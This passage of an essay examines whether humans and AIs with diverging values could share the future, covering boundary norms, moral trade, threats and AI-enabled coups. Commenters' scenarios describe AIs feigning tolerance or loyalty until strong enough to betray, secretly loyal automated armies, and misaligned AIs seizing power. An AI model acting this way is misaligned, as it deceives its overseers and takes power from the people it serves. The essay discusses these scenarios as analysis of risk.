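Carlsmith calls this outcome "a catastrophic waste of potential", but he still thinks it is a very different kind of bad outcome from one where someone kills everyone else and takes their things. Distant galaxies don't belong to us in any meaningful sense, so losing them to the sect is like losing a race to settle empty land. Being attacked by a murderous AI is like having your country invaded. People may compete hard for empty land, but they can't justify violence against a peaceful rival as they can against an invader.

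The scale of relative value doesn't capture this distinction because it measures only how good a future is. If my values are linear in resources and the sect leaves humanity only the Milky Way, the future scores barely above the 0 I would give a paperclipper that killed us all. If my values saturate, the sect's future might score close to 1. Someone with linear values could still care enormously about the difference, but only if they cared about something besides the total, such as whether we were murdered.

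Several readers of Carlsmith's essay questioned the example. One, Slimepriestess, thought paperclips made unfamiliar values look emptier than they usually are. A person can dislike death metal and still see the artistry in it, and an alien's creations might have some beauty even for someone who couldn't understand them. Another, oligo, pointed out that human paperclip lovers would probably have rival schools of paperclip design, heroes of the movement, friendships and love affairs. Their grandchildren might also lose interest. These details make the sect's future better than Clippy's, but they also mean that we may tolerate the sect partly because we imagine its members caring about much more than paperclips.

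Q Home made the opposite complaint, that the sect's rise might be less innocent than it looks. Calling the process consensual is odd if everyone can predict where the trades lead and most people object to the result. Each seller agrees only to a single sale, not to giving up the galaxies.

### Wanting others to get what they want

A reader of *An even deeper atheism* suggested another way humans' ideals could stay close. Even if our values differ, part of what I want might be for you to get what you want. Extremal Goodhart is a problem for goals that are merely correlated. If one goal refers directly to the other, optimizing the first doesn't have to sacrifice the second. In the earlier examples, Ben doesn't need to guess which ingredients Ann considers indispensable, because he wants her to have them, whatever they are.

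How well this works depends on more than how much Ben cares. Suppose he controls all resources and gives Ann a share $r$. His score is 0.9 times the share he keeps, plus 0.1 times Ann's satisfaction, which runs from 0 to 1. If her satisfaction is proportional to her share, his score is $0.9(1-r) + 0.1r$, which is highest when $r$ is 0. So Ben gives Ann nothing even though he cares about her, because each galaxy adds more to his score if he keeps it.

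If Ann's values saturate as in the earlier example, Ben's score is

$$0.9(1-r) + 0.1\,\frac{r}{r+0.001}$$

This is highest when $r$ is about 0.0095, so Ben gives up less than 1% of the universe and Ann gets about 91% of what she could have had. But if he gave her satisfaction a weight below about one in a thousand, he would again leave her with nothing. So a little concern for others can protect people who are easily satisfied, but it does much less for people who want as much of the universe as possible.

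If Ben holds a strict norm against crossing other people's boundaries, he won't break it for any gain. He won't take Ann's house or her atoms, however much he could make from them. The norm protects Ann whatever her values are, but it covers only what is already hers.

Readers of *An even deeper atheism* also disagreed about how much people care about strangers. One thought most people were largely selfish, citing how little the average person gives to charity. Another replied that society depends on very few people being willing to steal or kill whenever they could get away with it. Both could be right if people do little for strangers but still feel bound not to harm them. The first reader thought even selfish people would follow the rules, because they expect to deal with the same people again and don't want to get caught. An all-powerful person would have neither reason, so good behavior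 in ordinary life is limited evidence about what people would do with absolute power.

### Sadists and meddlers

Giving weight to other people's wishes sounds less appealing when they wish to hurt someone. If a thousand sadists want to watch a man being tortured, adding up everyone's preferences might favor the torture. Carlsmith rejects pure preference utilitarianism largely because of sadists. On his view, people may do as they like in their own backyards but may not torture anyone there, including digital minds once people can create them on home computers. Liberal societies often cross a boundary to stop a violation inside it, as when police enter a house to stop child abuse.

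Yudkowsky's examples often have this form. In his story "Three Worlds Collide", humans meet aliens who eat their own conscious, suffering children, and decide to intervene by force. Carlsmith points out that the story would be quite different if the aliens merely spent their resources on paperclips. If Fridman woke up in a peaceful civilization of paperclippers with no suffering and little happiness, he might be right to leave it mostly alone, even though he much prefers fun to paperclips.

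This answer depends on people agreeing about what counts as a victim. Someone who thinks eating meat is murder thinks her neighbor's dinner had a victim, and the neighbor disagrees. Two tolerant people might fight over a computer because one thinks the minds running on it are in agony and the other thinks it has no minds on it. A commenter called tailcalled raised a similar difficulty about children. Parents decide what their children eat and make them go to school, so a child's boundaries alone don't explain why abuse is wrong and compulsory schooling is fine. People usually explain the difference by appealing to harm, but they disagree bitterly about what is harmful. Carlsmith accepts that his ethic isn't neutral and has to draw on human values that not every agent would share.

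Meddling preferences cause a different problem. These are wishes about how other people live their own lives, such as a wish that the neighbors weren't gay or Mormon. If everyone's wishes counted equally, millions of disapproving strangers could outvote a man about his own marriage. Boundary norms prevent this by giving such wishes little or no weight.

But many high-minded values are meddling too. Carlsmith notes that a theory of how good the world is usually counts what happens in every backyard, including how happy and beautiful it is. If Ann believes nobody should spend their life in an experience machine, she won't be satisfied with half the galaxies while Ben fills the other half with these machines. A complete egoist wouldn't mind what Ben did with his half. Selfishness may make people's values diverge, but selfish people may be easier to share a universe with than idealists, as long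 as something stops them from taking everything.

### Whether respect survives reflection

Premise 3 is about values on reflection, so people's present decency helps only if reflection preserves it. Carlsmith doesn't claim that his ethic is natural enough for many kinds of agents to converge on it. The reader who suggested that our ideals might refer to each other thought it plausible but not obvious that such concern would survive, and only "if you pick the right human".

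Someone who reflects might decide that respect for boundaries was only a useful habit among creatures of roughly equal strength, and then drop it once she was much stronger than everyone else. In one online discussion of reflection, a participant said that the longer they thought about sympathy for other people, the less clear it became why they should keep it. They thought a person building a consistent set of values needs a reason to include each one, and that having no reason to reject it isn't enough. Someone who instead kept every value unless she found something wrong with it would be much more likely to stay kind.

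Ben also has to decide whether to respect Ann's present wishes or the values she would hold on reflection. If he follows her reflective values, he could end up overriding everything she says in favor of a version of her that she wouldn't recognize. Respecting her present wishes may mean helping her do things she would later regret, but she will at least recognize the life she gets. Ben can mostly avoid this choice by following boundary norms, because he can stay out of her house without knowing what she would want after much more thought.

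### Whether tolerant agents would last

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Steven Byrnes listed reasons people might doubt that a future in which boundaries are respected is likely, but he took no firm position himself. One reason is that any very powerful AI might have to care only about how the distant future turns out. Byrnes rejects this, citing humans as a counterexample because they can invent technology and also care about following norms.

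He took a weaker version of the worry more seriously. An agent that cares only about the distant future can keep promises whenever a good reputation is useful, and break them whenever it can get away with it. Other things being equal, it will have more influence over the distant future than an agent that also cares about norms. Technology might also make boundaries harder to defend, if nanobots that ignore them turn out to be easier to build than nanobots that respect or enforce them.

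Byrnes also thought that cooperation might become less useful. A human who wants allies has to win them over, but an AI can copy itself, and might take over other AIs' chips to run more copies. Few humans pretend to be loyal for years and then betray their friends at the best moment, partly because sociopaths tend to be impulsive. AIs could be more patient. They might reassure each other by exchanging source code, but Byrnes didn't see how one AI could prove that the code it sent was its own.

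Carl Shulman, who has written with Bostrom about digital minds, proposed a solution to this last problem. Two AIs could jointly build a third, in full view of each other, whose goal is to carry out their deal. They would then take turns handing over their resources to it in small amounts. The third AI could also check each side's secrets without revealing them to the other. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI and decision theory, credited the idea to Tim Freeman. The arrangement could let two AIs that distrust each other keep a bargain, but it gives neither of them a reason to include a party with nothing to offer.

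Seth Herd raised a more immediate concern, that an AI might behave tolerantly only until it was strong enough to stop. The thought experiment rules this out by stipulating that the sect will stay honest, which nobody could assume about a real AI. Carlsmith stresses that he isn't predicting that misaligned AIs will resemble the sect.

### A share for AIs with other values

If people should tolerate the paperclip sect, it is hard to see why they should give peaceful AIs no say. CEV would give all of humanity a say, not only the programmers who built the AI. Yudkowsky's reasons include fairness and not being a jerk. Carlsmith thinks the same reasons could favor including AIs, if we already share the world with AIs that are as intelligent as we are and matter morally. Excluding them because they aren't human would be mere prejudice. If having different values were the reason to exclude them,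 it would also exclude many humans, and in the limit the programmers would empower only themselves.

Wei Dai objected that handing over influence might be impossible to undo. Our descendants might study moral philosophy for millions of years and discover which theory is right, but by then AIs with other values could control most of the universe. Dai argued that it would be safer to keep the resources and share them later if sharing turns out to be right. Carlsmith replied that the programmers could use the same argument against the rest of humanity. They could take everything, reflect, and share it afterward if their idealized selves approved.

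Wei Dai answered that the two cases differ. Other people wouldn't trust the programmers to share, so an attempt to seize power would start a fight. Including all of humanity partly means not taking away power that people already have, while including AIs could mean giving them power they lack. The programmers also have good reason to distrust themselves, because small groups have a poor record of working out morality alone, and only humanity as a whole has made lasting philosophical progress. These are good reasons for programmers not to seize power, but they depend on who holds power at the time. If AIs already ran much of the economy, excluding them could also start a fight.

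Tamsin Leake proposed giving each party the share it would have had if things had gone fairly. Clippy would get some paperclips, but fewer than it could get by killing everyone, and having ruled a country would not give a dictator's values extra weight. This removes the reward for aggression, though someone would still have to decide what a fair history would have looked like. An AI that can copy itself could also abuse the proposal because, as tailcalled noted, anyone could flood the world with copies of the simplest being whose boundaries count.

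### What boundary norms leave out

Carlsmith admits that boundary norms may not be enough for even a minimally good future. Everyone could obey the law and respect property while love, joy, beauty and consciousness disappeared. In one version, all the conscious beings gradually lose their property or die out because they can't compete, though no one ever robs or attacks them.

Good things survive only if agents who care about them have enough power to preserve them. People who respect my boundaries would leave me my backyard, but what they do with the galaxies would still depend on what else they value.

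## Sharing power and trading when values differ

Premise 1 of the argument is that agents optimizing hard for their values on reflection will shape the future. Comparing ideal futures adds the stronger assumption that a single agent will decide what happens to everything. If power stays divided, I may never have to live in anyone else's ideal future. What matters then is how much I can get of what I want alongside people who want other things.

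### Values and the balance of power

Carlsmith suspects that the paperclipper is frightening largely because we imagine it as a dictator. A human who became superintelligent and rearranged the reachable universe to suit one utility function would be frightening too. People have never shared a utility function, and they get along partly because courts, elections and rivals stop any of them from gaining absolute power. On this reading, AI is dangerous because it could remove those checks, even if it did so on behalf of a person.

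Carlsmith also warns that dividing power among many AIs might not protect humans. Some people doubt that one AI will take over and expect many AIs with different values to keep each other in check. But an AI that wants staples and one that wants thumbtacks could fight, trade or sign treaties without either caring about people. Yudkowsky expects humans to be too weak compared with these AIs to offer anything in trade or defend themselves. The AIs could then live in peace with each other and still use people's atoms. Carlsmith broadly agrees, and concludes that good outcomes need the support of some powerful agents, though those agents don't have to rule everything.

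Carlsmith argues in a footnote that if value is fragile, adding more poorly aimed AIs hardly improves the odds that one of them shares my values, because the target is so narrow. Suppose each of a thousand AIs has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of having values close to mine. The chance that at least one does is about one in a million, but that AI would control only a thousandth of the resources. If my values are linear in resources, I should expect the same tiny share as with a single AI.

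The odds that some ruler shares my values are much better with people than with misaligned AIs. If one person in a hundred has values close to mine, a single ruler picked at random has a 1% chance of being one of them, while a group of a thousand would almost certainly include several. My values' expected share of power is 1% in both cases, but in the larger group someone who holds them can bargain for more.

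### The population growth objection

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Matthew Barnett agrees that I would probably fare badly if every powerful agent were indifferent to me. But he objects to the stronger claim, which he thinks many people believe, that each additional powerful agent with different values makes my situation worse. If other people's values diverge from mine, that claim implies that ordinary population growth is bad for me.

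Barnett doubts that he would be better off if Earth had 800 million people instead of 8 billion, even though he would have more relative power. He also doubts that adding 72 billion human-level AIs to today's population would make him worse off, unless the AIs were warlike, weren't integrated into our culture, or naturally banded together against humans.

One reader replied that Alice's ordinary activities don't usually leave Bob worse off, but that extreme optimization might. If she filled the galaxies with her favorite thing, he might be as unhappy as if she had filled them with paperclips.

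Barnett answered that people's values already diverge in ordinary life because people are mostly selfish, yet they still benefit from each other. A larger population means more invention, specialization and trade, so incomes rise even as each person's share of the total falls. Speaking selfishly, he would choose an America with 1950s values and four times the income over the America of the 2020s.

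Barnett is right about wealth, but people can't produce more galaxies. Suppose average income doubles when the population grows tenfold. My share of the economy falls to a tenth of what it was, but the economy is twenty times larger, so I can buy twice as much. But about 20 billion galaxies are within reach however many people there are. An equal split would give each of 800 million people 25 galaxies, and each of 8 billion people only 2.5. The smaller share is a real loss if my values are linear, and hardly any loss if one galaxy would satisfy me.

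Another reader similarly argued that, over a very long future, a smaller population might eventually develop the same technology, and each person would have a larger share. Barnett replied that without rapid progress in the coming decades he would die, and his values would then have little influence.

A third reader imagined a world where everyone wants lots of tasty food for themselves and nobody minds if other people starve. Judged by any one person's values, everyone else is a paperclipper, yet they would all agree to build an AI that feeds everyone. None of them needs to be in charge as long as the plan includes them.

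### How moral trade works

A moral trade is an exchange between agents with different values that makes the outcome better by each agent's values. In the Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider it the most likely route to a mostly-great future. One of their examples involves hedonists, who care only about bliss, and people who care mainly about wisdom.

Suppose each group controls half of all resources and has linear values. If each uses its half separately, each gets a relative value of 0.5. They could instead build a single society whose members are both blissful and wise. If it achieves 90% of the bliss the hedonists could have produced with the same resources, and 90% of the wisdom the other group could have, each group gets 0.9. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this arrangement a "hybrid good".

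Trade can also help a small minority. Suppose the hedonists control only 10% of resources, so that without a deal they get 0.1 and the wisdom group gets 0.9. The groups could agree to use half of all resources for the blended society and half for wisdom alone. The hedonists would then get 0.45 and the wisdom group 0.95, so both would gain. If the hedonists controlled nothing, however, the wisdom group could get 1 by ignoring them, and would agree to blending only out of generosity. Trade therefore doesn't help a group with no bargaining power, like the humans in Carlsmith's world of staple and thumbtack maximizers.

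Other trades are possible when groups want different resources. In a summary of the essay, Will MacAskill imagines environmentalists who want to preserve natural ecosystems and utilitarians who want to spread joy as widely as possible. The environmentalists could keep the Earth while the utilitarians settle distant galaxies. Groups could also trade if one is more patient than the other, or more willing to gamble on a galaxy that aliens may already have settled. And if most people care little about the welfare of digital minds, a minority who care a lot could offer them something in return for treating those minds well.

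Such deals often fail today because the parties don't trust each other, or because deals are too hard to find and negotiate. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent AI to make contracts binding and negotiation easy. Such AI might also remove one common reason to trade, since investors with equally good advice would disagree less about what an asset will be worth.

### When trade fails

Moorhouse and MacAskill are much less hopeful about trade between groups whose values are linear and who care about the distant future as much as the present. If each group's ideal use of resources is very specific, neither group is likely to get more from a compromise than it could achieve alone.

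Similar values can even make trade harder, so someone who agrees with me about almost everything may be a worse trading partner than someone with unrelated interests. In the Forethought essay, Annie and Bob both care most about worship, but they worship different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. No act of worship serves both gods, so Annie and Bob may each gain more from a deal with Claudia than from a deal with the other. The utilitarians who split over hedonium-1 and hedonium-2 could have the same problem. If the best mixture of the two gave each side only 40% of what it wanted, they would do better to divide the galaxies in half.

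Linear values may also become more common as people grow rich enough to satisfy their other wishes, so the timing of negotiations matters. Many people today might give up distant galaxies for a good life on Earth, but they would be less willing to make that trade once they had that life anyway. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that if one person in a thousand has altruistic values, altruists will make up about one in a hundred of the people whose values are roughly linear.

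Groups can also block trades between others. A majority might ban something it doesn't value but a minority values enormously. MacAskill compares this to today's laws against MDMA and psychedelics, drugs that a hedonist might consider among the best things money can buy. People might also vote to show loyalty to their group, without much thought about the result.

Threats could do more damage. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his galaxies. Whether he gives in or refuses, the world is probably worse by his values than if Alice had never existed. People with decent values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

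Carrying out even a few threats could ruin the future on views that weigh bads more heavily than goods. For example, if the suffering that one unit of resources can produce outweighs the happiness from fifty units, spending 1% of resources on carrying out threats cancels about half the value of the other 99%. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats. But they haven't studied threats closely, and there is little public research on them, partly because writing about threats could encourage people to make them.

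Whether trade could produce a mostly-great future therefore depends on both threats and the moral view in question. Moorhouse and MacAskill reach roughly these conclusions:

| Moral view | If people carry out some threats | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Value has an upper limit, and bads are subtracted from goods first | Likely, unless bads weigh much more than goods | Likely |
| Value has an upper limit, and goods and bads count separately | Unlikely | Likely |
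| Value has no upper limit | Uncertain at best, and unlikely if bads weigh much more than goods | Unlikely, unless the view combines unusually well with others |

### The 5 to 10 percent estimate

In his book *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill estimated that if humanity survives, its future will on average achieve under 1% of its potential value. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% because of the arguments about convergence and trade, then lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%, after further analysis. This is his best guess, and his case for optimism sets aside s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale), which he calls "a big caveat". People could cause such suffering by carrying out threats, among other ways.

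Readers challenged this outlook in April 2026, in an online discussion where Moorhouse answered questions. One of them disliked the essay's comparison of humanity to a ship looking for a small island. The reader argued that if we will probably miss the island, we should work on the ship and steer toward better waters, even if we never see the island. Moorhouse agreed that maximizing the chance of a great future could be a bad strategy, for example because it might lead people to give one group all the power and hope that it chose well. But he expected that people aiming for a great future and people making gradual improvements should usually act in similar ways, since concentrated power looks bad for both goals. The reader answered that the nearest good place can lie in the opposite direction from the best one, as the philosopher Gerald Gaus argued.

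Another reader thought future people would be so different from us that we should expect their future to have neutral value. Moorhouse replied that a future can be worth a tiny fraction of the best possible one and still be far better than today's world. Its joy and freedom would be just as real even if something much better had been possible.

A third participant worried that AI might be worse at philosophy than at persuasion, because AI training needs a lot of data or quick feedback, and philosophy offers little of either. This would be a problem for moral trade if people relied on AI delegates to tell them which deals to accept. A delegate good at persuasion and bad at ethics could talk them into giving up what they would most value on reflection. Someone else replied that AI systems had seemed pretty good at philosophy and strategy so far.

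### Takeover by a person or by an AI

Trade also fails if one person or AI takes all the power. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, wrote a 2025 report with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how a small group could use AI to stage a coup. As Davidson explained to Filan in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), even dictators depend on other people. After one military coup in Ghana, discontent grew so widespread that the soldiers handed power back to a more democratic government. With capable enough AI, a ruler could replace uncooperative officials, workers and soldiers with machines that always obey.

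The ruler might not need most of the machines. Davidson draws on a book by Naunihal Singh, which argues that military coups succeed when soldiers come to believe that everyone else already supports them. This is why plotters seize radio stations and announce that they have won. Davidson suggests that 10% of an automated army could be enough if it were secretly loyal to one person and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

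80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that some of the same dynamics could let either misaligned AIs or the people who control AIs seize power. If step 4 of the argument is right and other people are paperclippers relative to me, which of them succeeds makes little difference to the far future. Davidson argues that one person taking over the world might be even worse than an AI doing so. He also thinks that even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad, it would still deserve a lot of attention, because so few people are trying to prevent it.

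A reader replied that the one-tenth figure could support the opposite conclusion. Suppose an AI takeover would destroy all of the future's value and a human takeover only 10% of it. If a coup would prevent an AI takeover, for example by ending the race to build more powerful systems, the coup would be better than no coup if the chance of an AI takeover was otherwise above 10%.

Another participant answered that a coup might not prevent an AI takeover. Most people would oppose the plotters, so the plotters would have to trust their AIs, giving any misaligned AI an excellent opportunity to keep the power for itself. If the AIs handed power to the plotters, this would suggest alignment had gone well and an AI takeover had never been very likely. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 30% overall, but only 2% in the cases where AIs would obey a coup leader. In those cases, a coup would reduce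 the future's value by 10% to avoid an expected loss of 2%. A coup in one country also might not stop an AI race between countries.

For the most part, people may not have to choose between preventing an AI takeover and preventing a human one. Davidson expects many of the same measures to help prevent both, such as checking AIs for secret loyalties and monitoring what they do.

How bad a human takeover would be depends on what the ruler does next. One writer argues that rulers behave badly partly because they have to compete for power, and that a mildly kind person whose power was completely secure would tend to become kinder over time. On this view, putting one person in control of the most powerful AI may be the safest option. An immortal ruler with even a small chance each day of deciding to seek real moral progress would eventually do so.

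A critic objected that the ruler might first ask the AI for some foolish change to his own mind, after which he would never seek moral progress. Let $g$ be the small daily chance of the good decision and $b$ the small daily chance of an irreversible bad one. The chance that the good decision comes first is about

$$\frac{g}{g+b}$$

If the bad decision is four times as likely as the good one on any given day, the first one the ruler makes has a 20% chance of being the good one, however long the ruler lives. Extra time doesn't improve these odds, so secure power can make a good outcome likely only by making the ruler wiser.

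### A calculation

The relative value scale can help compare two ways of improving the future, making an AI takeover less likely and making human-directed futures better. Let $p$ be the chance that humans direct the future, $h$ the relative value for me of a human-directed future, and $a$ the relative value of one directed by misaligned AIs. The expected value is

$$ph + (1-p)a$$

Suppose $p$ is 80%, $h$ is 0.05 (the bottom of MacAskill's range) and $a$ is 0. The expected value is then 0.04. Raising $p$ to 90% adds 0.005, while raising $h$ to 0.10 adds 0.04, eight times as much. The next table repeats the comparison with other starting values, always raising $p$ from 80% to 90% or $h$ by 0.05.

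| Value of human futures | Value of AI futures | Expected value at the start | Added by raising the chance of human control | Added by improving human futures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.048 | 0.001 | 0.04 |

Improving human futures adds the same amount in every row. The benefit of keeping humans in control depends on the gap between $h$ and $a$, and it exceeds the benefit of improving human futures only if that gap is more than 0.4. If other people's futures are worth hardly more to me than an AI's, as in the third row, preventing an AI takeover barely changes the score. The table doesn't show how hard either improvement would be. Doubling the value of human-directed futures could be far harder than making an AI takeover ten percentage points less likely, or far easier, because few people have tried.

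If other people's futures are worth so little to me, I might conclude that I should seek power. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this and reject it as the main lesson. They imagine someone with a billionth of the world's power, in a world where values don't converge at all. The future is on course to be worth a hundred-millionth as much to this person as it would be if they ruled. Increasing their power a hundredfold over a lifetime would raise that to about a millionth.

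Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this with a world where humans, AIs and aliens broadly converge, the chance of survival is 80%, and the future given survival is worth 10% of what it could be. In that world, the same person could do as much good by raising the chance of survival by one in a hundred thousand. They think a career could achieve more than that, so they would act mainly as if values converge broadly. They consider broad convergence more likely than the popular view that humans converge with each other but not with AIs, because anything strong enough to lead all humans to a target as narrow as a mostly-great future might work on AIs too.

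Their comparison assumes that value in the two worlds can be measured on one scale, which is debatable. A more practical objection to seeking power came up in the debate about coups. Only one person or a small group can win a contest for power, and I almost certainly won't be among the winners, so I would do better to join everyone else in preventing it.

The expected-value calculation leaves out important considerations, including futures full of suffering, which score below 0. I set AI futures at 0 or slightly above, but an AI could produce a future like that, and so could a cruel human ruler. The scale also gives no special weight to boundary norms, so it ignores how anyone came to own the galaxies, as with the paperclip sect.

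The score also gives almost no weight to the deaths of people now alive. About 8 billion people would die if a misaligned AI killed everyone, but their lives are a negligible part of the value a universe could contain. In the first row, making an AI takeover ten percentage points less likely raises the score by only 0.005. If a takeover would kill everyone, the same change would save 800 million lives in expectation.
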